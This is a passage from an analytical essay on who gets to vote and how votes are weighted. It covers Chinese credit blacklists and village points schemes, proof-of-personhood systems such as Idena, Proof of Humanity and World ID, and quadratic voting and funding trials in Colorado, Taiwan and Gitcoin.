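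Five years later, the Chongqing Municipal People's Congress left credit out of its list of disqualifications. Its *重庆市村民委员会选举办法* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, disqualifies people whom the Party has expelled, people who have received a criminal punishment, people who have used clans or criminal gangs for illegal activities, and people who have organised or joined illegal religious or cult activities. Every villager aged 18 or over has the right to vote unless the law has deprived them of political rights. A separate exception covers people whose mental illness or disability prevents them from exercising that right.

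A listing could still count against a candidate, because the revised rules require "good conduct" and the village election committee checks each candidate under the guidance of county and township officials. The rules also don't expressly repeal the 2020 procedure. But a blacklisted villager would have a good argument that a bureau's trial procedure can't add a disqualification that the municipal legislature left out. The 2025 catalogue supports that argument, because it lets local authorities add penalties that reduce people's rights only on the basis of local legislation.

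The same four disqualifications appear in the 2025 amendment to the national law on village committees. Yang (2025) presented the draft to the national legislature in *关于《中华人民共和国村民委员会组织法(修正草案)》的说明*, explaining that candidates would also have to support the Party's leadership. The draft therefore added tests of criminal record and political loyalty, but no credit test. It also required the village Party organisation to discuss important matters before they went to the villagers' assembly or its representatives. This requirement probably matters more to most villagers than the debt list does, because it affects what they can vote on.

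### Is the list a fair test for office?

Liu Guixiang, a senior official at the Supreme People's Court, told Xinhua in 2016 that the restrictions on political posts matched the Party's campaign to discipline its own members. A sensible argument for the restrictions is that someone who can obey a court order but refuses has shown a disregard for the law that is relevant to a job making or enforcing it. The court also has to identify particular conduct and give its reasons in writing, so a judgment defaulter at least knows the accusation, unlike many applicants who failed a Southern literacy test.

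The argument fails if the debtor can't pay. A debt list that includes people too poor to pay would keep them out of office, much as Mill's rule on poor relief would have kept them from voting. In 2025 the Supreme People's Court published nine model cases on telling debtors who won't pay from those who can't, and it warned judges against "mechanical" enforcement. In one, over a traffic accident, the court found that the debtor had fallen into hardship and resolved the matter through a settlement and public aid. In another, a debtor with cancer persuaded a court to lift the restrictions so that he could travel for treatment, then went to Macau to gamble. The second case shows why courts are reluctant to accept claims of hardship without proof.

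Courts can now also give debtors a grace period of one to three months before listing them. In 2024 they made 2.457 million new listings, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and restored the credit of debtors in 2.821 million instances. The number of people on the list fell for the first time in a decade. If new listings dropped because courts checked more carefully who could pay, they had probably been wrongly listing many people before. But changes in the number or type of cases could also explain some of the drop.

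A blacklist also treats very different offences alike. MERICS found that a company with an unpaid fine of 600 yuan, less than 100 dollars, could appear on the same list as one that had defaulted on loans of more than a billion. A rule that barred people from office based on that list would treat those responsible for either company the same. A score could reflect the size of the debt, but somebody would then have to decide how large a debt makes a person unfit for office.

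A mistaken listing can keep someone out of village office for years, even if it is later corrected. Liu said in 2016 that a court would have to consider an objection within three days, but the rules that took effect the following year allow 15 days for the first review alone. Chongqing's election committees publish the final candidates five days before a village election. A candidate who first discovers a mistaken listing during the eligibility check may win an appeal too late to run, and the next regular election is five years away.

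Other agencies have used blacklists against conduct with no clear connection to honesty. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. These cases make Chongqing's 2020 procedure look riskier than a ban limited to judgment defaulters, because if any agency's blacklist can disqualify someone from village office, officials have more ways to keep a critic off the ballot.

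In *Untrustworthy*, Daum argues that China has fewer restraints on such experiments because it lacks free media, a healthy civil society and independent courts that could check the police. A debtor can appeal to a higher court, but that court belongs to the same system that runs the list and reports its success.

### Points in cities

Some local governments have tried to grade everyone, rather than sort people into two groups as a blacklist does. Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, is the best-known example. In the mid-2010s it began scoring residents, adding points for conduct such as charity work and deducting them for offences. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University, reports that only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had such a scheme.

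The brief summarises a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of a city of one million people, which they call "Meritown" to hide its real name. Their findings therefore shouldn't be taken as a description of Rongcheng. They analysed the city's 2019 scoring rules and 45 other policy documents, spent time in three communities between 2019 and 2022, and carried out more than 100 interviews with residents and officials.

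Every adult in Meritown started with 1,000 points and an A grade, on an eight-grade scale from AAA to D. Traffic police, banks and other bodies supplied records, while staff of village and neighbourhood committees reported everyday behaviour such as rubbish disposal. The rulebook listed 124 ways to gain points and 265 ways to lose them.

| Conduct in Meritown | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
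| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Running a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| A public school teacher working as a private tutor | −20 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| A drunk-driving conviction | An AAA grade falls straight to B |

Adding such different things together produces odd results. Three hundred hours of volunteering cancelled out the penalty for abusing a family member, although few people would call someone who had done both trustworthy. The bankruptcy rule could penalise an honest manager whose company failed. Anyone using this total to choose candidates for office would not know which quality they were selecting for.

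Residents with an AAA grade received benefits such as discounts on heating, and those with a D faced police monitoring. The brief reports no effect on anyone's vote, but it does describe an effect on promotion within the government. Public servants had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible, and from 2020 they could earn these points only by volunteering. A public servant with caring duties in the evenings could therefore lose the chance of a senior post without having done anything dishonest.

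The scheme also penalised petitioning, a form of political participation. Chinese citizens can legally petition the authorities about a grievance, although local officials often discourage it. Among the 71 offences serious enough to lower a person's grade at once, political offences were the largest group, at 25%, and 67% of these involved petitioning the local government. Residents had equal votes, but they could still lose a grade for complaining about the people in power. This may be a more serious restriction than the limits on candidates, since far more people have complaints than want to stand for office.

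The rules also favoured some groups. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties and had 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents. These figures describe the rules and don't show how many points villagers actually lost. Government staff had more ways to reach the top grade than ordinary citizens, though they also faced closer scrutiny, including penalties for playing cards at work. Local officials decided what counted as good conduct, and government staff had the best chance of earning credit for it, which resembles entrenchment even without any link to voting.

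MERICS says that city schemes work like airline loyalty programmes, that joining is voluntary, and that the central government has banned punishments for low scores. Only about 5% of people in Xiamen had activated an account, and 15% in Hangzhou. Meritown's 2019 rules, by contrast, covered every adult and exposed people with the lowest grade to police monitoring. Meritown may have been unusually strict, and some schemes changed after the central government stepped in. Either way, Meritown's harshest rules are poor evidence of how people in other cities live.

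### Points in villages

Village schemes usually offer smaller rewards but are closer to the people they score. In July 2020 the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs and the office of the Party's rural policy group encouraged villages across the country to adopt them. *How Does Points System Facilitate Rural Revitalization?* (2025) examines one of the government's model cases, Xinqi, a village of 767 households in the north-western region of Ningxia.

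The villagers' representatives elect a committee of three to five people to award the points. Every Friday the committee visits households and scores them on matters such as cleanliness and participation in public affairs. It publishes the results each month. The village's Party and administrative committees nominate a second team to check the scores. Villagers can earn points by attending meetings, training for a job, volunteering or helping to bring in investment. They can lose points for littering, gambling, refusing communal work or accepting an "excessive" bride price.

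Each point is worth about one yuan at a village shop that sells household goods and farm supplies. In a little over a year, villagers accumulated 20,000 points, or about 26 yuan per household, and redeemed them for 4,500 items. Attracting outside investment to local industry earned 50 points, or about 50 yuan, which is unlikely to have influenced anyone's business decisions.

The researchers report cleaner streets, better relations between neighbours and more participation in village affairs, but little effect on industry or living standards. They relied on observation, documents and 22 interviews conducted between 2021 and 2023. Eleven interviewees were officials, village leaders or coordinators of the scheme, who had reason to speak well of it. The changes may be real, but without a comparison village the researchers can't separate the effect of the points from that of other anti-poverty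 spending and official attention to a model village.

Villagers in Xinqi can exchange points for goods, and the study describes no rule that turns points into extra votes or a right to stand for office. The points can still influence how people take part in village governance, because villagers may lose them for criticising the village in public, expressing dissatisfaction with the monthly performance of its two committees, or inciting opposition to the village committee. A resident who wants to challenge the village committee's members at the next election therefore risks losing points for criticising them, as an opposition candidate normally would.

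The money at stake is tiny, so the pressure comes mostly from the neighbours. One villager reported following rules without fully agreeing with them because otherwise "people might think I don't support the collective". Local officials drafted the original rules and village meetings later revised them, but the researchers warn that elites and majorities may have more influence over what counts as good behaviour. Xinqi has responded with anonymous voting, rotating seats on the scoring committee and independent monitors. Those measures could make the scoring fairer, but even an impartial committee would have to penalise criticism as long as the rules deduct points for it.

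## Proving that each voter is one person

Proof-of-personhood schemes check only that each account belongs to a different real person, then give each verified account one vote. Unlike a village that awards points, they don't have to decide what counts as good conduct. The trust score has two values, verified and unverified, and determines only who can vote. All verified people are supposed to have equal voting power.

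Governments can use birth registers and identity cards to prove that each voter is one person. An online group with members in fifty countries may have no authority that they all trust, and some members may have no identity papers. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews schemes that try to do without trusted certifiers. Idena tried this with puzzles, and Proof of Humanity with vouching. World ID certifies people by scanning their eyes with a purpose-built device.

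### Idena: everybody takes the test at once

Idena, launched in August 2019, is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A newcomer gets an invitation and joins a validation ceremony, which is held every one to three weeks and starts at the same moment worldwide. Participants have two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle shows a series of pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a sensible story. Other participants make the puzzles from pairs of random words, and the answer that a large majority chooses counts as correct. An account gains a vote after passing its first few ceremonies. The account loses its status if its owner then misses or fails several.

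Idena's test relies on timing as much as on the puzzles. Everyone takes it at the same time, following Douceur's point about simultaneous tests, and few people can solve two sets of puzzles in two minutes. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates that an unusually quick solver might get two accounts through, or very rarely three, but the evidence is anecdotal.

Idena doesn't require anyone's passport or fingerprints. Its public ledger stores each account's status, balance, test history and payments. An account is controlled by whoever knows its private key, a secret number that works like a password nobody can reset. To discourage people from selling accounts, Idena locks 20% of each account's earnings as a stake. A seller who keeps a copy of the key can withdraw the stake after the sale, which destroys the account's verified status, so buyers have little reason to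 trust sellers.

Verified accounts earned money as well as votes, because the project also aimed to provide a basic income. Between January 2020 and May 2022, the median reward was about $14 per ceremony period.

### Who controlled Idena's accounts

As the Idena network grew, groups of accounts began sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. The money then went to currency exchanges and didn't come back. Such regular payments suggested that one person was running many accounts automatically, which requires having the accounts' private keys. Later, people found modified copies of Idena's software that hid the keys from the people taking the tests. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part for payment in local currency.

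Real people were solving the tests, as intended, but an operator could pay them for a few minutes' work and keep control of their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. They put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, while even the lowest reward, $1.60 for about 15 minutes, came to $6.40 an hour. An operator could therefore pay the local rate and still make a good profit.

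Idena first put warnings on the test screens, but they had little effect. In March 2021 it changed the rules so that accounts could openly join a pool and share one node, the computer that does an account's work for the network. The pool operator received the earnings and decided how to distribute them. In return, the whole pool had one vote.

This made the pools visible but also cheaper to run. If a pool had *a* accounts and a node cost *n* to run, its node costs fell from *a* × *n* to *n*. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, which peaked at 15,778 accounts.

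Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that joined or closed within moments of each other, and for earnings that flowed to the operator and never returned. Every pool showed signs that the operator held its members' keys, although the payment pattern was mixed in two. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, leaving 23 separate operators. These operators together controlled about 40% of all accounts and 48% of rewards, and the three largest controlled 19% of accounts.

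The evidence that operators held the keys is strong, but it is harder to show that their recruits didn't understand the arrangement, because willing customers of an account-management service would have the same payment records. On that point, the study relies on admissions by the two largest known operators and on the absence of advertising, lawsuits or customer complaints, which a real service of that size would probably have produced. One Egyptian operator had shared footage of children taking the tests. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its currency, so this is partly an insiders' account, though an unflattering one. The recruits' consent matters less for voting, since the operator could have cast the votes either way.

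| Accounts on 7 May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On their own | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In small pools | about 12% | about 12% | about 9% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

The one-vote rule kept the operators from taking over. If every pooled account had kept its vote, the 23 operators would have started with about 40% of the total. Acting together, they could have won a simple majority with the support of a sixth of the remaining accounts. Changes to Idena's rules needed a supermajority, and the operators could have blocked any proposal that required two thirds. With the rule in place, independent accounts held most of the votes and used them to change how the network paid rewards. Rewards then depended partly on how much currency an account had locked up, with diminishing returns for larger sums. This made puppeteering less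 attractive, but it ended the original promise of equal rewards.

By then votes on Idena were no longer equal, since an independent account carried more than 80 times the voting weight of an account in a large pool. That was reasonable where one operator controlled the whole pool, but the rule also took votes from relatives who shared a pool to save the cost of running separate computers. The rule worked only because the operators cared more about money than power. An operator could have withdrawn its accounts from the pool and got all their votes back after three ceremonies, though Ohlhaver and colleagues found no case of this.

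A fair vote needs both uniqueness, meaning that each account has a different human behind it, and independence, meaning that each of those humans makes up their own mind and can act on it. Idena's experience shows that the first doesn't guarantee the second, since a perfect test of uniqueness would have admitted all of the Russian operator's recruits. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that people who share sources and biases can also form a hidden bloc, so a voting system should give extra attention to proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree. But a voter who agrees with her friends can still change her vote, while one whose key belongs to an operator can't. Treating both as failures of independence could justify taking votes away from any close-knit community.

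AI threatens the uniqueness test too. Idena's puzzles kept bots out until May 2022, but that was before models that can interpret pictures were widely used, so it is poor evidence about the models of 2026. In August 2022 the project started adding visual noise to the pictures to make them harder for AI. A program can run in a thousand copies at once, so the two-minute limit that restricts a person to two or three accounts hardly restricts it. Once software solves the puzzles as well as people do, simultaneous testing loses most of its value unless everyone has to attend in person.

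### Proof of Humanity: vouching, videos and a court

Proof of Humanity started registering people on the Ethereum blockchain in 2021. Applicants submit a video of themselves, pay a deposit and find at least one registered member to vouch for the application. Any registered member can challenge the application for several days. Kleros, an online court, decides disputed cases, and a successful challenger takes the deposit. If no challenge succeeds, the applicant joins the register and gets the deposit back.

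Vouching alone would be open to the collusion that Douceur described. The deposit and the challenge make each false entry risky, provided somebody notices it. *Proof of Humanity* (2024), an ethnographic study of the project, reports over 17,000 registrants within two years. Checking every pair for duplicates would take about 144 million comparisons. Members also have to judge whether a video shows a real person, and Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that AI-generated fakes make such checks unreliable. Honest people also lose some privacy, since other members must be able to see the face behind an account to challenge it.

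The members governed the project through a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that manages its money and rules by votes recorded on a blockchain. *Democracy Awakens*, the launch statement Berman co-wrote, promised members that the DAO would value every voice equally. *Creation of the UBI DAO* (santisiri, RustyTheGamer et al., 2021) proposed moving control of the project's basic-income currency to a separate body. Members approved the plan, which kept one person, one vote for the register and let people delegate their votes.

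The equal votes didn't prevent a bitter conflict. One camp formed around Kleros, whose developers had built much of the system, and another around Democracy Earth, a group that promotes online voting. In *Making sense of recent drama in Proof of Humanity*, a discussion on the project's forum, one member complained that people were voting on technical proposals according to which camp they liked, without checking whether the proposals would work. Another doubted that a highly technical project should be run democratically without some condition on who votes, an argument similar to Mill's.

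The court also drew suspicion. *On PoHs ugly judicial underbelly and a way forward* accused Kleros of an "inherent conflict of interest" in the register's governance. The objection has some force even if Kleros never misused its position, because a court that decides who is a member also decides who can vote, and the court's developers were one side in the political dispute.

*A Peaceful Fork* (clesaege.eth, santi.eth and Andrei, September 2022) proposed splitting Proof of Humanity in two, and members approved the split that November. According to MEDLab's case study, *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026), each side had to write a constitution, and members would choose a version of the project by voting for its constitution. Only the version that Kleros supports still appears to be active. A later proposal, published on Goverland, a site for DAO votes, called for repealing the split on the grounds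 that there was no evidence the rival version existed. It also blamed a formula for delegated votes for leaving some registered people's votes uncounted.

MEDLab blames the failure on members having no proper place to deliberate, since they argued in separate chat groups. Blockworks' *Made by Humans but Governed by Code?* cites ethnographic research that attributed it to unclear rules about who could decide what. Neither problem involves false accounts. A more accurate register would have made the count of the two camps more accurate, but the vote could still have settled the dispute only if the losing side accepted the result.

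### World ID: scanning the iris

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, uses a football-sized device called the Orb to photograph both of a user's eyes. Software converts the pattern of the iris, which differs from person to person, into a string of numbers called an iris code. If the code is new, the user gets a World ID. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that users can later prove they hold the ID with a phone app and camera, which check them against the encrypted record. World says that it can't read this record and that there is no central database of individuals.

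Some form of the iris code still has to be kept, or the system couldn't tell that a person was registering for the second time. The comparison also has to be very accurate. With 18 million people registered, the system has to compare each newcomer's code with 18 million others, and any of those comparisons could produce a false match. To turn away fewer than one genuine newcomer in a thousand, it would need a false-match rate below about one in 18 billion comparisons. With a billion people registered, the rate would have to be below one in a trillion. A false match is a false exclusion, and the victim can't fix it because they can't change their irises.

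An attacker might also deceive the scanner. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote World's white paper, in which World expects that the Orb "may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors". They also cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese websites were offering World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Buyers of these accounts get credentials that belong to real, unique people, as the operators did in Idena. Puppeteering became common in Idena only after the stake had made accounts hard to sell, so better protection against sales might lead buyers to pay people to cooperate instead.

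### Personhood credentials and Buterin's objection

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a more general design that doesn't have to use biometrics. An institution, which could be a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. Credential holders can then prove to a website that their credential is valid without giving a name, for example with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each website receives a different code for the person, which stays the same on every visit, so the website can refuse a second registration. Neither the websites nor the issuer can link the codes to track the person across websites.

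An organiser could use those codes as an electoral roll without names, accepting one ballot per code. But a holder could still sell or lend the credential, and the privacy that protects honest voters would make this harder to detect. Investigators found Idena's pools because every payment was public. If the same operators had controlled 500 unlinkable credentials and paid people in cash, they might have left no records to trace.

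Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum objects to the one-per-person rule itself. In a June 2025 blog post, reported by the trade news site Biometric Update, he granted that private digital IDs looked like a great victory for protecting votes and social media from fake accounts. But he worried that strict enforcement could in effect force people to do everything online under one public identity. Someone can now keep one account for work and another for criticising the government. If every website accepts only one account per person, they lose the second account, even if no website knows their name. According to BeInCrypto, Buterin also argued that such systems make coercion easier, especially under authoritarian governments, and that biometric checks can go wrong.

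He would prefer several independent ways of proving identity, so that no single one becomes compulsory. Gitcoin's identity score, which combines many weaker signals, comes closer to this. As early as 2019, he wrote that a second identity should be much harder to get than the first, but that making one impossible to get could be harmful.

The objection is more persuasive for social media than for voting. A person may have good reasons to keep two accounts on a discussion site but has no claim to two ballots. If five institutions issue credentials and an election accepts any of them, someone who qualifies with all five could vote five times unless the institutions compare their records, which would sacrifice some privacy. A strict credential used only in elections would avoid much of the problem Buterin describes, but it would be hard to stop other organisations from asking for it too.

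### World's growth and the orders against it

World's recent partnerships show how easily such a credential spreads to other uses. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists Zoom calls, electronic signatures, dating profiles and concert tickets, and each company chooses the level of verification it requires. In October 2026 World outlined checks for AI agents acting on a person's behalf, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). These uses are commercial, so the votes in Idena and Proof of Humanity are more direct evidence of how verified humans govern something together.

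By July 2026 more than 39 million people had joined World's network, but an Orb had verified only about 18 million of them, according to Eightco (2026), a company that has invested in the project. This matters for voting because an account without a scan doesn't show that its holder is a unique person. In April 2025, Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reported that 12.35 million of 26.1 million IDs belonged to people who had been to an Orb.

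Regulators have stopped the scans in several countries, often because World rewarded people for taking part. The Philippine privacy commission called the payments undue influence and the iris scans "excessive and not necessary" for proving humanity (GMA News, *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*). Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World ID, told the Daily Tribune (2025) that it would ask the commission to reconsider, and its local operator said it didn't store, sell or buy biometric data. In November 2025, Thailand ordered the company to delete 1.2 million people's scans (The Record, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, 2025). The company paused scanning there and planned to challenge the order in court, according to Biometric Update. Germany's data protection authority ordered deletions in December 2024 (OECD,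 *Worldcoin's iris-scanning AI halted over GDPR privacy breaches*, 2024).

Colombia's order is the hardest for World to answer with better technology. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports that the regulator made the closure final in June 2026 and told the companies to delete all iris codes collected in the country. The regulator held that encrypting or fragmenting biometric data doesn't make it anonymous if the system can still single out an individual. A scheme that refuses second registrations has to single people out, so under this reasoning it always handles personal data. World could still operate lawfully if people gave free and informed consent, but the regulator found that payment had compromised their consent.

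These orders would cause problems for any worldwide vote that relied on the Orb. People in Colombia can no longer register at home, so such a vote would exclude most of them for a reason unrelated to whether they are human. And once World deletes a person's iris code, it can no longer recognise that person, who could then travel abroad and register as someone new.

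## Quadratic voting trials and Gitcoin's identity score

Fake accounts are a bigger problem when voters can choose how strongly to back each option. Under quadratic voting, everyone receives the same number of credits to divide among questions, and casting n votes on one question uses n squared credits. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) argues that majority rule gives too little weight to people with a strong interest in the outcome, so a majority that barely cares can override a minority that cares a great deal. Quadratic voting lets the minority concentrate its votes, and it still satisfies the anonymity condition.

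### Why the price is squared

The first vote on a question costs one credit, the second three and the third five, so the total cost is the square of the number of votes. Suppose a voter with 10 credits cares three times as much about housing as about parks, and thinks an extra vote is equally likely to matter on either. Her best choice is to cast three votes on housing, for 9 credits, and one on parks, for 1, which matches the strength of her preferences. At a flat price of one credit per vote, she would put all ten on housing. If the total cost were the cube of the number of votes, and she could buy fractions of a vote, she would cast only about 1.7 times as many votes on housing as on parks. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* likewise argues that a flat price lets highly opinionated voters dominate, and that a cubed one discourages people too much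 from showing what they care about.

When all voters have equal credit budgets, their votes show only how much each voter cares about one question relative to the others. Someone who cares deeply about every question has no more credits than someone mildly interested in all of them.

The squared price also gives people a reason to pose as several voters. With 100 credits, one account can buy 10 votes on a single question. If the same person splits the credits evenly between four accounts, each account buys 5 votes with 25 credits, for a total of 20. Splitting a budget evenly between k accounts multiplies the votes by the square root of k. The gain is larger if the organiser gives every account its own 100 credits, because four accounts can then cast 40 votes, the same fourfold gain as in an ordinary election.

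When people vote with money at a flat price, splitting it between accounts gains them nothing, because each dollar carries one vote in any account. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculated what it would cost an attacker to match all the votes cast on 50 proposals in five DAOs. Under quadratic voting, an attacker who split the money between accounts would need an average of $6,600 at ENS and $74,900 at Uniswap, roughly 1,500 and 4,000 times less than at a flat price. A visible attack might bring out more voters, but closing that gap would take a great many of them.

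Making accounts expensive helps less than one might expect. If each extra account costs c dollars, the attacker can get at most 1/(2√c) votes per dollar. When accounts cost $1 each, an attacker with $10,000 can get 5,000 votes, while an honest voter who spends the same sum through one account gets 100. If accounts cost $100 each, the attacker can still get 500.

### Colorado's spending bills

The first political trial of quadratic voting had no problem with fake accounts because the voters were 41 state legislators. In spring 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives had to advise their leaders on which bills should share about $40 million. The year before, each member had voted for 15 bills, which left what Representative Chris Hansen called "this big blob" of bills with similar totals (The Colorado Sun, 2019). This time each member received 100 tokens to divide among 107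 bills and voted anonymously by computer.

Nobody spent all 100 tokens on one bill. Members gave some extra votes to the bills they wanted most, but many spread their votes widely. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin. Hansen, who led the experiment, said the poll gave "a better signal with less noise".

The poll couldn't show that the money went to better bills. Hansen said many of the bills would "undoubtedly" have received funding under any procedure. Party leaders still settled the final list and funded some bills that had ranked low, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger thought this reached a similar outcome more simply. That comparison is weak because House members mostly chose bills from their own chamber and may not have known much about the Senate's.

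Members also seem to have voted strategically. Two of the session's most important measures, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, got relatively few votes. Hansen believed his colleagues had saved their tokens because they expected those measures to be funded anyway. If he was right, a low total could mean that members didn't care about a bill or that they thought it would pass without their votes, and quadratic voting doesn't show which.

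The method later spread for a while to Senate Democrats, Senate Republicans and state agencies, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* by RadicalxChange, which helped run the polls. One task force used it to choose among 19 proposals on behavioural health and strongly backed a new state agency, which the governor then endorsed. In other cases the governor's office didn't adopt the results, which disappointed some participants.

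The Colorado legislature's experiment with quadratic voting ended because the poll was secret. Democrats first released its results publicly in 2023, according to KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023). In January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that the anonymous poll broke the state's open meetings law. The judge called quadratic voting "a useful tool" but held that the public had a right to know how each legislator ranked bills, according to Roberts's *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*. Roberts runs a group that campaigns for open government.

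Hansen had valued the anonymity because it protected members from pressure by colleagues, but it also hid their votes from constituents, who have a much stronger claim to know them. The ruling left room for an open version, but House Democrats replaced the system that spring, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*.

### Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon

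Taiwan has tried quadratic voting with a larger public in its Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for projects that use technology and open data to improve public services. The competition adopted the method in 2019 to bring the results closer to what people need, according to Tang and Peng (2019) in *“Quadratic Voting” and “Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax”*. Between 2020 and 2024, participation ranged from 5,400 people, as recorded in the Presidential Hackathon's *2022總統盃黑客松 民眾平方投票結果* (2022), to almost 12,000 in 2021, a figure from Taiwan's Presidential Office.

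Each voter gets 99 points. Ten votes for one project would take 100, so nobody can cast that many. Nine votes use 81 points and leave 18 that can only go to other projects. Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has said that people on average vote for five or more projects, so most see at least one favourite among the 20 that go forward.

The 2024 figures look different. The Presidential Hackathon's *2024民眾平方投票* (2024) lists 7,267 participants and the number of people who backed each project. The backer counts total 12,905, or about 1.8 projects per participant. If about one in nine participants didn't vote, as in the 2020 results, the average would still be only about two.

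| Project in 2024 | Voters | Votes | Votes per voter | Top 20 | Final 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts for older people | 1,742 | 15,082 | 8.7 | yes | no |
| Medication safety assistant | 763 | 5,808 | 7.6 | yes | no |
| Medicine supply | 437 | 3,477 | 8.0 | yes | yes |
| Dementia care resources | 485 | 3,217 | 6.6 | yes | no |
| Water and power resilience | 355 | 2,926 | 8.2 | yes | yes |
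| Remote care with AI | 326 | 2,420 | 7.4 | no | no |
| Care records for remote areas | 38 | 195 | 5.1 | yes | yes |

Supporters of the leading project cast an average of 8.7 votes each, close to the maximum of nine. They may have been very enthusiastic, or an organisation may have asked its members to vote for one project. The table doesn't show which, but either way most of them can't have been weighing up many proposals. The quadratic rule also made little difference to the order. Ranking the projects by number of supporters would have produced the same top eight, with only the third and fourth changing places, although people might have voted differently under another rule.

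Judges as well as public voters helped choose the 20 projects in the Presidential Hackathon's *2024總統盃黑客松_初審入選前 20 強團隊* (2024), which left out one project with 326 supporters and included one with 38. The project with 38 supporters also reached the final ten, listed in the Presidential Hackathon's *2024總統盃黑客松_複審入選前 10 強團隊* (2024), while the most popular project did not. The judges' role limited both what a well-organised campaign could win and how much the voters could decide.

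The hackathon used the method again in September 2026. According to its voting guide, the result counts towards each project's "social impact" score in the first review. Voters had to confirm an email address and a phone number, which doesn't rule out someone voting more than once.

### Quadratic funding and the value of a fake donor

Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software and other public goods, applied the squared rule to donations. Sponsors supply a pool of money, and the public's gifts determine how to divide it. Under quadratic funding, the match for each project starts as:

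raw match = (the sum of the square roots of the gifts)² − the sum of the gifts

One gift of $100 earns nothing, because the square root of 100 is 10, and 10 squared minus 100 is zero. If a hundred accounts give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the raw match is 10,000 minus 100, or $9,900. The platform then scales all the raw matches up or down to fit the pool. In this example, three projects have each raised $100 and share a pool of $5,100:

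| Gifts | Raw match | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| One of $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Four of $25 | $300 | $150 |
| One hundred of $1 | $9,900 | $4,950 |

The formula rewards broad support, which a fraudster can fake by dividing one gift between a hundred accounts. Since the matching pool is fixed, the extra money comes from other projects. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, examined early Gitcoin data and found many small gifts scattered across projects, along with a significant amount of mutual support between projects. Mutual support can be a sign of collusion, but people who work in the same field also tend to like each other's projects.

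Real donors can distort the result too. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) explain that the formula finds the best level of funding only if donors are selfish. They prove that it overfunds a project when people also give for the sake of others who benefit. Suppose two people would benefit from one project and one person from another, and all three would value the money equally. The first project deserves more, but if the third person has a thousand friends who each donate out of loyalty, the second project takes nearly the whole pool.

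Six of the eight volunteer round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects. One said that donors choose projects they know or have a connection to. Another thought popularity corrected itself over time, because projects that failed to deliver lost support. *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay on blockchain funding, is more critical, arguing that even where identity checks work, the winners are often founders with the time and contacts to mobilise voters. It offers no measurements of how often this happens.

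### Passport's stamps and scores

Gitcoin introduced Passport, which human.tech now runs as Human Passport, to counter fake accounts. A user collects stamps, each of which is evidence that a real person is behind the account, such as control of an established account on another website. The stamps add up to a score, and Gitcoin can refuse to match donations from anyone below a threshold. People below the threshold can still donate, but their donations don't affect how the matching pool is divided.

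Stamps are indirect evidence. Someone with a long and varied online history can collect them easily, but an honest newcomer or a person who avoids leaving personal data online may not collect enough to pass. A patient fraudster can also gather enough of them.

Gitcoin has also scaled a donor's influence by score, so donors with little evidence of their identity have reduced influence rather than none. This does less harm to real donors who score low, but it lets more fake support through. If a hundred fake accounts gave $1 each and the formula treated each gift as 25 cents, they would still generate a raw match of $2,475.

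Later versions added a machine-learned model that checks for patterns typical of fake accounts, which spares honest users the work of collecting stamps. By October 2025, a donor could qualify with a model score above 50 or a stamp score above 15, according to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025). Donations also had to exceed $1. Because either score is enough, an attacker can choose which test to try to pass.

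### Discounts for donors who give alike

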